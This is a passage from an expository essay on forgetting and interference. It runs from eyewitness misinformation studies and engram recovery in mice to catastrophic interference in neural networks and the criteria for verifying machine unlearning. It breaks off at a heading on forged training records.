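McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. People chose between the hammer and a tool that had not been shown or mentioned before, such as a wrench, instead of between the hammer and the screwdriver. When the false answer was not an option, misled people did as well as the others.

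A made-up example shows what the two tests measure. Suppose that each group has 100 people, of whom 40 remember the hammer before anyone misleads them. Among misled people who do not remember the hammer, half remember the screwdriver and choose it if they can. Everyone else without a relevant memory guesses, and half of them guess correctly. The number of correct answers would then be as follows:

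| Group | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, all 40 hammer memories intact | 55 | 70 |
| Misled, 20 of the 40 hammer memories erased | 40 | 60 |
| Misled, all 40 hammer memories erased | 25 | 50 |

When the screwdriver is an option, the score falls by 15 even though nobody has forgotten anything. A lower score on this test therefore cannot prove that the false detail damaged the old memory. When the wrench replaces the screwdriver, the score falls only if people have lost access to the hammer memory.

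Erasing 20 memories lowers the score by only ten correct answers, because half of the people affected guess correctly. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) made a related objection in *The Fate of Memory*. They granted that misleading information might leave the original memory unharmed, but argued that the new test might be too insensitive to detect any harm. Equal scores do count against the idea that the false detail replaces the true one in most people, since the score would then be close to 50, but they cannot rule out erasure in a few.

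Equal scores are also compatible with blocking. The test shows people a hammer, so they only have to recognise it, and they might still say "screwdriver" if asked to name the tool. Other researchers timed the answers on a test without the false option. Misled people were as accurate as the rest but slower, on both correct and incorrect answers, so the false detail had evidently interfered with something.

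Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the choice between two items with a yes-or-no question about each, so a person who remembers both tools can accept both. A "no" to the hammer is still ambiguous, because the person may remember the hammer but believe the text instead.

### Switching a forgotten memory back on

In all of these tests, researchers infer what is stored in memory from people's answers. In mice, they can bypass the cue and directly stimulate an engram, the brain cells and the connections among them that hold a particular memory.

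To do so, they inject viruses that carry new genes into part of the hippocampus. The genes become active only in cells that are firing, and only while the mouse's food is free of a certain drug, so the researchers can choose which experience to label. Depending on the gene, the labelled cells either glow under a microscope or can be made to fire or fall silent by light from an implanted fibre. Using light to control cells in this way is called optogenetics.

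*Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference* (Autore, O'Leary and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to retroactive interference. Mice spent ten minutes in box A with two identical objects. An hour later, some of them spent ten minutes in box B with a different pair. The next day the mice returned to box A, which now held one object that belonged there and one that did not. Mice tend to explore what is new, so a mouse that remembers the original pair spends longer with the out-of-place object.

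The ten mice that had never had objects in box B spent more time exploring the object that was out of place. The ten mice that had encountered objects there explored both objects equally, as if neither were out of place. Another 14 mice experienced both boxes but took the test in box B, and they performed well. The second experience had therefore harmed only the memory of the first.

Autore and colleagues also found that forgetful mice had as many active cells during the test as the others, but fewer of these cells were from the engram for box A. Cells that the researchers had labelled in box B became active instead. This is what McGeoch's response competition would look like in the brain, with the new memory being recalled in place of the old one.

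To see whether the old memory was still there, researchers put nine forgetful mice in a neutral box with the original objects for five minutes and stimulated the cells for box A with light. Five minutes later, these mice passed the test. Eight others went through the same procedure without light and failed.

A natural reminder also worked. Mice recovered the memory after five minutes in box A with the original objects, but not after five minutes with the box or the objects alone. Five minutes is too short to teach an untrained mouse the task, so some trace of the original memory must have remained. A reminder 24 hours before the test made no difference, so the reminder's effect was short-lived.

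The mice could have formed a new link between the objects and box A during the light stimulation, because the objects were in view while the cells for box A were firing. A second experiment is less open to this objection. Mice received electric shocks in a box and then spent two hours in a cage full of interesting things. The next day, these seven mice froze less in the box than eight mice that had gone straight back to their home cage, a sign that they were less afraid. Autore and colleagues gave other mice the same shocks and the same distraction, then stimulated their labelled cells in a different box. The nine mice that received light froze more while it was on. They received no shocks during the stimulation, so they could not have learned the fear then.

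In a further comparison, light caused as much freezing in 12 mice with interference as in 12 without it. The interference had apparently not weakened the recall that light could trigger, although a modest difference could go undetected in groups this small.

Reminders can also mislead. Ten mice that spent five minutes with a false pairing of object and box later behaved as if it were the original pairing, and few of their original engram cells became active. Like the misinformation experiments, this experiment does not show what happened to the original memory.

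Interference also seems to depend on the old memory being active. Autore and colleagues used light to silence the cells for box A while nine mice explored the objects in box B, and these mice did not forget. This fits Melton and Irwin's proposal that an old answer weakens because it keeps coming to mind during new learning. But Autore and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation: the memory of box B may need some of the same cells, so silencing them may have prevented the mice from forming a proper rival memory.

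O'Leary and colleagues (2024), in *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, found that mice can also recover memories that were lost over a longer period without a planned interfering task. Mice that had explored two identical objects could tell one of them from a new object a day later, but not two weeks later. Three minutes of light just before the test restored the preference for the new object in eight mice, while 11 mice that received no light showed no clear preference.

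Light had a modest and uncertain effect. O'Leary and colleagues used an index that runs from −1, for a mouse that explores only the familiar object, to 1, for a mouse that explores only the new one. Light raised the index by about 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.34. A brief reminder an hour before the test had a larger effect, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.54, though only five mice received it.

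After two weeks, the labelled cells had fewer and smaller dendritic spines, the outgrowths where a cell receives signals from others. Stimulating the cells with light still brought back the memory at that stage, so a memory can apparently survive the loss of some of its connections. O'Leary and colleagues do not claim that this is true of all forgetting, and they accept that severe amnesia may destroy the engram.

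Forgetting is hard to infer from behaviour. For example, mice that repeatedly visited the empty box after training lost their preference for the new object within a week. This could mean that they forgot the old object faster, but they also explored both objects more than usual, so they may have remembered the old object and been surprised to see it again.

### Interference in the first hours after learning

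*Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting* (An, Yang and Wang, 2026) provides the main evidence that interference changes the engram itself. Mice learned the locations of two objects, and the researchers moved one object before testing the mice the next day. Between learning and the test, some mice spent 30 minutes exploring a new chamber full of toys. This made them forget if it happened up to two hours after learning, but not if it happened four hours after. Ten minutes in the chamber had no effect, and neither did a 30-minute visit before learning.

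The effect of a drug that stops cells from making new proteins depended on timing in a similar way. Mice forgot if they received it one hour after learning, but not if they received it four hours after. Many neuroscientists believe that consolidation requires new proteins, so An and colleagues conclude that interference works only while the memory is still consolidating.

They also recorded cells in the hippocampus through a miniature microscope on each mouse's head. Seven mice explored the chamber half an hour after learning, seven explored it four hours after, and seven never did. Two cells counted as linked if they were active within the same second. In mice that never explored the chamber, about 48% of the links from learning reappeared at the test. The share was significantly lower in mice that explored it after half an hour, but not in those that explored it after four hours.

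Cells that first became active in the new chamber were active again at the test in both groups that had been there. These cells were mixed in among the well-connected ones at the centre of the network in the mice that forgot, but stayed at its edge in the mice that remembered. When An and colleagues silenced the hippocampus while mice explored the chamber, the mice did not forget.

An and colleagues argue that interference prevents the engram from stabilising, and does not merely make it harder to retrieve. The recordings show that the network differed between mice that forgot and mice that remembered, but it is less clear how closely these differences track forgetting. A statistical model that used them classified 15 of the 21 mice correctly. Labelling every mouse "remembered" would have been correct for the 14 mice in groups that remembered.

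More importantly, An and colleagues recorded the network while the mice were failing to remember. A mouse that retrieves the wrong memory, or none, should also show fewer of the old links, even if the old engram is intact. To distinguish erasure from blocked recall, they would have needed to try restoring the memory with light or a reminder, which they did not do.

Early interference evidently does not always destroy a memory. In Autore and colleagues' experiments, interference came one hour after learning or, for fear learning, immediately afterwards. Both times fall within the period in which An and colleagues' mice were vulnerable, yet light brought the memories back. The tasks and the parts of the hippocampus differed between the studies, so the results do not contradict each other.

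Drugs that block the production of new proteins do not always destroy a memory. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) cites a 2015 experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which mice received such a drug after learning to fear a box. The mice later showed no fear in the box, but they did show fear when the researchers stimulated the cells labelled during training. In other experiments, a second dose of the drug shortly before the test restored the memory, perhaps because it returned the animals to the bodily state in which they had learned.

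Gisquet-Verrier goes further and doubts that the labelled cells store the memory. She points out that exercise makes a muscle grow, and stimulating the muscle may reproduce the movement, but the muscle does not contain a record of it. Similarly, light might set off a memory stored elsewhere in the brain. If she is right, these experiments still show that the memory exists, because the light must have something to set off, but they do not show where it is.

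### Why recovery proves more than failure

A single successful recovery can prove that a memory survived, if the method of recovery did not supply the answer. Tulving and Pearlstone therefore had to rule out guessing, and Autore and colleagues had to show that five minutes with the objects was too short to teach the task. Even then, only part of the original memory may have survived.

A failed attempt to recover a memory shows only that one cue did not work on one occasion, and nobody can try every cue. Gisquet-Verrier describes forgetting as a temporary failure of retrieval that becomes permanent if the person never meets the right cue. An observer could not tell a memory forgotten this way from one that had been erased.

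A failure to recover a memory can still be evidence that it is lost, depending on how often the method recovers memories known to exist. If a reminder that brings back 95% of intact memories fails, the memory is probably gone, unless there was good reason to expect that it had survived. If the reminder brings back only 20% of intact memories, its failure is only very weak evidence of loss.

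## Why training a network on one item changes its answer to another

In the late 1980s, Neal Cohen and Michael McCloskey, who had earlier disputed the claim that misinformation overwrites an eyewitness's memory, ran the word-pair experiment on a neural network. The network forgot the first list much faster than people do. As with people, it was unclear whether the old answers had been erased or were still stored but no longer produced. But a network is easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can read every weight and calculate how training on one item will change the answer to another.

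### Catastrophic interference

In McCloskey and Cohen's first experiment (1989), a network learned 17 sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 3, until it answered all of them correctly. It then learned 17 sums that include a 2. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second set, and to 30% after two. French (1999), in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, gives the score as 1% after about ten passes and zero after 15.

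The two sets of addition problems had very similar inputs. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, the points where numbers enter the network, and consecutive digits shared two of their three units. The plus sign switched on one more. So 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 each switched on seven units and had six in common, although their answers differ.

In the word-pair experiment, McCloskey and Cohen gave the network two patterns at once, one for the cue and one for the list it should answer from. This meant the network could keep both responses to a cue, and it did learn both when training mixed the two lists. When it was trained on the second list after the first, it gave almost none of the old responses, and its answers tended to resemble the new ones instead. People given the same amount of second-list training still remembered about half of the old responses. Changing the number of units,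 changing the size of the learning steps, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights did not solve the problem, which McCloskey and Cohen called catastrophic interference.

Networks that had to recognise items did no better than those that had to recall each item's partner. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found that they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. ("Connectionist" is an older term for neural networks used to model the mind.) They also didn't get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones with more learning, whereas people do.

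French traces interference to the weights that all items share. This sharing makes networks useful because it lets them apply what they learned from some items to others they have never seen, but it also means that learning anything new can disturb every old answer.

Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that nobody teaches arithmetic in such strict blocks, since children's exercises keep including old sums after new ones appear. When they gradually phased new sets in and old ones out, the network still answered 91% of the first set correctly after 35 passes without any practice on it. The collapse therefore depends heavily on training the new items alone, and an engineer who wants a network to forget can do that.

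### What relearning revealed

Hetherington and Seidenberg also looked for savings, the measure Ebbinghaus had used on himself. They trained a copy of McCloskey and Cohen's network on the 1s for 40 passes and then on the 2s for another 40. It then answered only 12.5% of the 1s correctly. Next they trained it on the 1s together with sums that include a 3, which it had never learned. Its score on the 1s rose to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five.

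The network did about as well on the 3s over the same five passes, so this recovery, though large, is not enough to show savings. Over the first 25 passes as a whole, however, the network made significantly fewer errors on the 1s than on the 3s. A fresh network learned both sets equally fast, so the 3s were not simply harder. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the weights still held information about the 1s. A stricter comparison would have used a network that had learned only the 2s, in case training on the 2s prepares the weights better for one set than for the other.

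A similar effect appeared in a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 written words, including "tint". Twenty rounds of training on "pint" alone made its pronunciation of "tint" worse, but two rounds on "tint" then made it better than it had been before the training on "pint".

*Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory* (Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham, 1993) returned to Ratcliff's task and measured forgetting by how many passes a network needed to relearn the items. On this measure, standard networks kept at least 80% of what they had learned. But French notes that later work also found deeper forgetting, where networks do not relearn as easily.

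French suggests that some animals may forget as completely as networks do. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had to switch to 8, so they showed no savings from the earlier training. French thinks the new interval may have erased the old one. But the 8-second habit could also have interfered with relearning and hidden any savings. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

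Networks can even regain old answers without retraining on them. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a network 100 pairs of random patterns, each a string of ten 0s and 1s. They then trained it on five new pairs alone, which damaged the old answers, and retrained it on some of the old pairs. Early in the retraining, its answers to the old pairs left out improved almost as much as its answers to the retrained ones, even when only ten pairs were retrained and 90 were left out.

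Because the pairs were random, knowing some of them gave no clue to the rest. Hinton and Plaut explain that learning spreads each pair over many weights, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. They compare the network to a camera that has lost its focus. Someone with a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same scene can work out how to correct the blur in any other picture from that camera. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) reports the same effect and gives the same explanation. If the effect also occurs after deliberate confusion, someone who knows a few of the forgotten items could bring back others.

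A later experiment suggests that practice makes a network slower to forget old answers. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image network on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a red object. They added one question at a time while continuing to train the network on the old ones. With each round, the network needed less retraining to reach 95% accuracy on an old question. They also trained copies of the network on a new question alone. The more often a copy had practised the first question, the more slowly it forgot that question.

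Interference was worst between the first two questions, so experiments with only two tasks, like McCloskey and Cohen's, may exaggerate how badly networks forget. The network learned most new questions faster than earlier ones, so its faster relearning of old questions must have come partly from general skill with such pictures.

### The effect of one training step

How a network trains determines how strongly one item interferes with another. Suppose a network answers an input x with a single number. The gradient of that answer, g(x), has one entry per weight, giving how fast the answer rises as that weight increases.

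Now the training program takes one step on a different input, x′. Let s be the slope of the loss at x′, meaning how fast the loss rises as the answer to x′ rises. If the loss is half the squared error, s is simply the answer minus the label. Gradient descent then changes the weights as follows, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step:

change in weights = −η × s × g(x′)

The answer to x depends on the same weights. To find how much it changes, multiply the change in each weight by the matching entry of g(x), then add up the results. For a small step, this gives:

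change in the answer to x ≈ −η × K(x, x′) × s

K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients g(x) and g(x′), which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel.

If K is large and positive, a step that lowers the answer to x′ also lowers the answer to x. If K is zero, the answer to x doesn't change, and if K is negative, the two answers move in opposite directions. K also explains why networks generalise. When two photographs of cats have a large positive K, training on one improves the answer to the other, because both should get the same label. When the labels conflict, the same effect makes the other answer worse, which is interference.

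French found in an earlier workshop report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, that networks forget most when the old and new items have overlapping representations and the network's answer to the new item is far from its label. The overlap corresponds to K in the formula, and the distance from the label corresponds to s. In the last layer, the gradient of the answer is the activity that arrives there, so this layer's contribution to K is the dot product of the two representations.

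French therefore tried to reduce the overlap between representations by strengthening the most active units for each item and weakening the others. The network forgot less, but the method failed on large sets of items because it left too few distinct representations for them all. The hippocampus may keep memories apart in a similar way.

Stephan Lewandowsky reduced interference by coding inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Judging by the formula, this helps because the dot product of two random inputs then tends to be close to zero. Two random strings of 0s and 1s usually share some 1s, which add to their dot product, and nothing subtracts from it. With −1 and 1, matches still add to the dot product, but mismatches subtract from it.

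Hinton and Plaut used a closely related quantity to explain how unpractised pairs recover. They measured how far a step on one pair helps another by the cosine of the angle between the two directions of steepest descent. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For random strings of 0s and 1s it averages 0.25, so practising one pair does little for any other. But the effects of many pairs add up. If training covers 50 pairs, an unpractised pair gains 0.25 from each of them, while a practised pair gains 1 from itself and 0.25 from each of the other 49:

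(50 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

At the start of retraining, an unpractised pair should improve about 94% as much as a practised one. This estimate assumes that the network has no middle layers and that its weights were damaged at random. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

### A forgotten answer that returns

The smallest example is a linear unit with two weights, which multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the products. The gradient of its answer with respect to the weights is the input, so K is the dot product of two inputs. With inputs of length 1 and a learning rate of 1, one training step brings the answer exactly to the label.

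The unit has weights w = (1, 0) and has learned to output 1 for the input A = (1, 0). It has not been trained on the similar input A′ = (0.8, 0.6), for which it outputs 0.8 instead of the true value, 0. K for A and A′ is 0.8.

- **Confusion:** Train A′ to the false value −0.45. The slope is 0.8 − (−0.45) = 1.25, so the weights change by −1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1, −0.75). Now w = (0, −0.75), and the answer to A is 0.
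- **Correction:** Train A′ to its true value, 0. The slope is −0.45, so the weights change by 0.45 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.27). Now w = (0.36, −0.48), and the answer to A is 0.36.

A looks forgotten after the first step, but by the end of the second, more than a third of the answer has returned without any further training on A.

A unit that never learned A starts at w = (0, 0). It already gives the correct answer to A′, so the correction changes nothing and its answer to A stays at 0. Adding the confusion makes no difference, because the unit's weights go to (−0.36, −0.27) and then return to (0, 0). So the 0.36 must come from the original learning of A.

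Training on A′ can move the weights only along the direction of A′. Learning A had moved them from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and part of that movement, (0.36, −0.48), is at right angles to A′, so training on A′ cannot change it. After the confusion, the weights were the sum of this surviving part and a new part, (−0.36, −0.27). The surviving part contributed 0.36 to the answer to A and the new part contributed −0.36. These cancelled to give an answer of 0, so what remained of A was available but not accessible.

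Relabelling A itself, by contrast, erases what the unit learned. If the unit trains on A with the label 0, the slope is 1 and the weights change by −1 × (1, 0), which gives w = (0, 0). A unit that never learned A has the same weights, so the two would behave identically in any test or further training.

How much survives depends on how similar A′ is to A. The table shows this for other inputs of length 1 whose true value is also 0.

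| K between A and A′ | False value for A′ that brings the answer to A down to 0 | Answer to A after A′ is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 (A itself) | 0 | 0 |

The less similar the substitute is to A, the more extreme the false value must be to hide A, and the more of A can come back. Even relabelling A itself erases it only if the new label is the answer a unit that never saw A would give. Training A to −1 would leave w = (−1, 0), which no longer gives the old answer but still differs from the weights of a unit that never saw A.

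### What changes in larger networks

The example avoids this problem because an untrained unit obviously answers 0. For a real network, the engineer usually does not know what a retrained model would answer, and so does not know which label to aim for. Real networks also start from random weights, so they have no obvious point to return to.

The linear unit also has only one layer. In a deeper network, many combinations of weights produce the same answer to A, and training stops changing the weights once the answer matches the new label. If most of the change is in the last layer, relabelling A itself changes the network's answer without erasing everything in the earlier layers that helped produce the old one.

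K is also constant for a linear unit, but in a deeper network it changes as the weights change. The formula then holds for each small step, but the starting weights alone are not enough to predict the result of a long training run. French describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts earlier learning.

Finally, a real network has learned many other items with the same weights. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) studies how these items affect attempts to forget. It analyses a method in which each step reduces the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Its theory depends on coherence, which measures how closely the curvature of the loss around the trained weights lines up for different samples. When a network with a single output fits its samples exactly under squared error, the coherence between two samples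 is the size of K.

If the forget set and retain set are highly coherent, the two halves of each step largely cancel out and the network hardly changes. Forcing more forgetting damages answers that the network should keep. Chang and Khanna also prove, for a small image network, that samples are easier to forget if the network had to memorise more of their random noise. This noise has little in common with other samples, so changing what the network learned from it affects other answers less.

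However, in their theory, unlearning succeeds when the weights move away from the trained solution and do not return. Some of what was learned may still remain. In the worked example, the confusion also moved the weights far from where they had been, but part of A remained.

Accuracy is an unreliable sign of forgetting. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate drop in performance, and can change an answer for good reasons without losing information. They instead define forgetting as a loss of consistency in the learner's predictions, and found it in every kind of deep learning they tested. Their measure covers more than a score on old tasks, but it still describes a network's current predictions and does not directly show what further training could bring back.

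### Interference within a prompt

Language models can also mix up items within a prompt, the text they receive before they answer, but this happens without training or any change to the weights. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-J, an early open model with about six billion weights. He gave it ten invented facts, such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by other text, and then had it complete a sentence about what Paul has. When the text in between just repeated "Humpty Dumpty", accuracy fell slowly as the text grew longer. Ten new facts did much more harm, especially when they gave the occupations of the same ten people, although none contradicted the first list. Shared cues therefore cause interference here too, as they do when people learn A-B and then A-D. But the sentence about Paul's guitar was still in the prompt when the model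 failed to use it, so only retrieval failed. A new prompt without the distracting facts would remove the interference, whereas deliberate confusion changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every later prompt.

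## What would count as erasing a training sample

To find out whether a person still has a forgotten memory, a psychologist can only try to bring it back. An engineer can also compare an unlearned network with a retrained model. But the two may be alike in their answers and differ in their weights, so researchers use "forgotten" in several senses. Four of them, from the least to the most demanding, are:

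- The network gives wrong answers on the forget set.
- Its answers match those of a retrained model.
- Its representations match those of a retrained model.
- No test on its weights can tell it from a retrained model.

### Wrong answers

A model retrained without the forget set still gets much of it right because it has learned from similar items, so a right answer does not prove that a network memorised a picture. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) retrained image classifiers without 100 photographs of one celebrity but kept others of the same person. The retrained classifiers got 15.3% of the 100 wrong. In the same experiment with 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the retrained classifiers got 19.3% wrong.

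Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a score from Feldman to separate what a network memorised from what it could have worked out anyway:

memorisation of a sample = chance of the right answer after training with it − chance after training without it

The chances are taken over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose that networks trained with a certain photograph always name it correctly, and that networks trained without it do so 85% of the time. The photograph's score is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat "chair", its score is close to 1, because hardly any network would answer "chair" without having trained on that picture. When every sample in a forget set scores close to 0, the network may already be about as good as a retrained one, and the owner can leave it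 unchanged.

A wrong answer is also poor evidence that a sample has been erased. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined which other labels a network rated as likely when its top answer was wrong. They used 2,000 unseen images to find a cut-off that the correct label clears about 95% of the time. They then listed every label that cleared it for each image in the forget set, which was 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10.

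| Method | Forgotten images with a wrong answer | Of these, images with the true label still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 431 | 132 (30.6%) |
| Further training on the retain set | 192 | 112 (58.3%) |
| Random labels | 380 | 173 (45.5%) |

After the network trained on random labels, the true label was still a plausible answer for nearly half of the images it got wrong. The same was true for almost a third of the errors made by the retrained model, which had never trained on the images, so only the excess over that rate can be a sign of memory.

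### Removing samples or removing a subject

The right retrained model for comparison depends on what the owner wants to remove. Suppose a woman asks a company to remove 20 photographs of her, and its training data contain 500 others of her. A network retrained without the 20 would still recognise her. If she wants the network to stop recognising her, the right comparison is a network trained without any of the 520.

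Triantafillou and colleagues call removing particular samples "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour, though the forget set may contain only a few examples of it. The usual definition of machine unlearning describes what they call untraining. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every example of the subject.

The distinction matters for deliberate confusion because training a network to give a wrong name for the twenty photographs will probably also change its answers to the other 500. The two groups are similar, and K between them is large. The wider change is damage if the aim is to remove only the twenty photographs, but it is intended if the aim is to stop the network recognising the woman.

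Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" leave open whether they describe the method or the result, since removing a few samples can change nothing or remove a whole concept. They acknowledge that their own definition has a more serious limit, because some abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, come from so many samples that nobody could say which ones to leave out of the comparison.

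### Answers that match a retrained model

In output forgetting, a network's answers no longer show the forget set, whatever remains inside it. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, make this exact by requiring the distribution of its answers to match a retrained model's on both the forget set and the retain set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between the two models on m test inputs:

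distance = (1/m) × sum over the inputs of ‖unlearned prediction − retrained prediction‖²

They say that Retrain Equivalence holds when this distance is no greater than a chosen tolerance, ε.

A prediction here means the full list of scores, not only the top answer, because unusual scores can reveal a deletion. A retrained classifier is fairly confident about some pictures in the forget set and unsure about others, as it is with any new pictures. When Golatkar and colleagues trained a network on random labels for the forget set, its confidence on those pictures clustered around chance. Anyone who compared its scores on those pictures with its scores on others could have seen that the forget set had been treated differently. They call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Deliberate confusion is at particular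 risk of this because the training doesn't naturally stop when the network reaches the retrained model's level of uncertainty.

### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference means guessing whether a given sample was in a network's training data. It works because networks tend to be more confident about samples they trained on. The simplest method is to guess "yes" whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold. This often fails because any good network is confident about easy samples, even if it never trained on them. A better method is to train many networks, some with the sample and some without, and check which group the target network resembles on that sample.

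If unlearning succeeds, an attacker should do no better against the unlearned network than against a retrained model. Shi and colleagues' main comparison treats lower membership-inference scores as better, but a score below the retrained model's is not necessarily an improvement. Retraining scored 86.92%, and random labels overshot that target by scoring 74.21%.

An attack may also fail because it is weak. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that membership inference on the forget set is the wrong test if the owner wants to remove a subject. An attacker might be unable to tell that the woman's twenty photographs were in the training data even though the network still identifies her in every other picture of her.

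### The same answers from different representations

A network can match a retrained model's answers perfectly and still differ from it internally. Yong and colleagues prove this by construction. They start with a retrained model whose last layer multiplies the representation by weights to produce scores. If the representation has more numbers than there are scores, some changes to it cancel out in the last layer. Adding one of these changes to the representation of every sample in the forget set keeps every answer the same, but the representations no longer match those of the retrained model.

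Suppose the last layer adds two numbers. For some photograph, the retrained model's representation is (2, 1), so the score is 3. Adding (1, −1) changes the representation to (3, 0) but leaves the score at 3. But subtracting the second number from the first now gives 3 instead of 1.

Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest. It proves that such a network can exist but doesn't show that any unlearning method produces one. The added change also need not contain the old answer, since it might only mark the photograph as belonging to the forget set.

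Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that output scores cannot prove forgetting. In their proof, they take any network, even a properly retrained one, and add to its hidden layer a copy of all the features that the original network computed, connected to the output with weights of zero. The network still gives the same answer to every input, and so gets the same result on any test of its outputs, including accuracy, membership inference and distance from a retrained model. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation, can recover anything it could have recovered from the original network.

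A cruder method, which needs no added features, is to delete the output for one class. Accuracy on that class drops to zero, but every hidden layer stays the same. A full comparison of outputs with a retrained model's could reveal this trick, because the remaining scores might differ, but it could not reveal the hidden copy.

The best reply is that real unlearning methods do not add a spare copy of the old network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grant that without such a copy, outputs can be enough to verify unlearning. For example, an auditor who knows the features that enter the last layer can determine that layer's weights exactly from enough outputs. The copy is also useless to someone who can only query the network, and Yong and colleagues also consider output tests useful in that situation. The copy matters when someone can read the weights or train the network further. Output tests can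 therefore show that unlearning has failed, but concluding that it has succeeded requires an assumption about the network's internals.

Examining a network's internal representations also requires a comparison with retrained models. A probe can often pick out the forgotten class even in a network that never trained on it, because the class resembles others the network learned. Retrained models also differ from one another by chance. Yong and colleagues therefore train ten of them and check whether the unlearned network's representations differ from those of the retrained models by more than the retrained models differ from one another. They also compare the directions in which unlearning and retraining shift the representations.

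A network that scores outside the range of the retrained models has not matched them, but one that scores inside it may still hold information that the chosen measure misses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reporting results for every layer, since a method could leave information in a layer that nobody probes. They also count results below the range as a failure. If a probe recovers less than it does from retrained models, the method has erased too much, and someone with access to the weights can detect this.

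### Weights that no test can tell apart

Golatkar and colleagues set the strictest standard. They require that

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) ) = 0

Here D is all the training data, Dᵣ is the retain set, w stands for the trained weights and S is the unlearning procedure. P(S(w) | D) is the probability distribution over weights after training on D and then applying S. P(S₀(w) | Dᵣ) is the distribution after training on only Dᵣ and then applying another procedure, S₀. In the simplest case S₀ changes nothing, so the second distribution is that of ordinary retrained models. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical.

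S₀ must not use the forget set. Otherwise S could leave the weights unchanged while S₀ discarded the retrained weights and trained again on all the data, which would satisfy the formula without any forgetting. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy it, so Golatkar and colleagues look for a procedure that keeps the loss on the retain set low as well.

The formula covers any test computed from the weights, including accuracy, membership inference, probes, relearning tests and tests that nobody has thought of yet. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence between the results of any such test is never larger than the divergence between the weights. If the divergence between the weights is zero, no such test can tell the networks apart.

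Few methods can achieve exactly zero, so many researchers use a looser version, (ε, δ)-unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and colleagues. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

Pr[retrained weights in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned weights in R] + δ

and the same with "retrained" and "unlearned" swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, for instance, no result is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

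Checking either version is hard because it means comparing distributions over a huge number of weights. Golatkar and colleagues managed it for a tiny classifier by training it 100 times. Their method reduced the divergence from 103.16 to 0.72 nats, a unit of information in which a fair coin flip is worth 0.69. For deeper networks, they could calculate only an upper limit on the information that remained. With one of their methods, the limit was about 3,300 nats for the 100 celebrity photographs and 33,400 for the 100 CIFAR-10 images. The true amounts may be far smaller, but we cannot conclude from these limits that the images are gone.

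Some simpler models meet the strictest standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from hand-designed features and used a formula to calculate the last layer from sums over the training samples. To delete a sample, they subtracted its share of the sums, recalculated the layer and rechecked any choices that might change. The result matched retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests they tried, apart from rounding errors. But with hand-designed features, the classifier was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the method cannot delete anything from that network's training data.

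Exact deletion does not hide who asked for it, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 256 small models deliberately trained to memorise their data. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance at spotting deleted samples, but one who also had the old model could usually identify them. This attacker ranked a deleted sample above one that had not been deleted 95% of the time when 250 samples were deleted at once, and almost always when only one was. The attack works because the difference between the two sets of weights is built from the features of the deleted samples. Exact deletion makes the new model equivalent to one that never saw the data, but it does not change existing copies of the old model.

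### Forged training records

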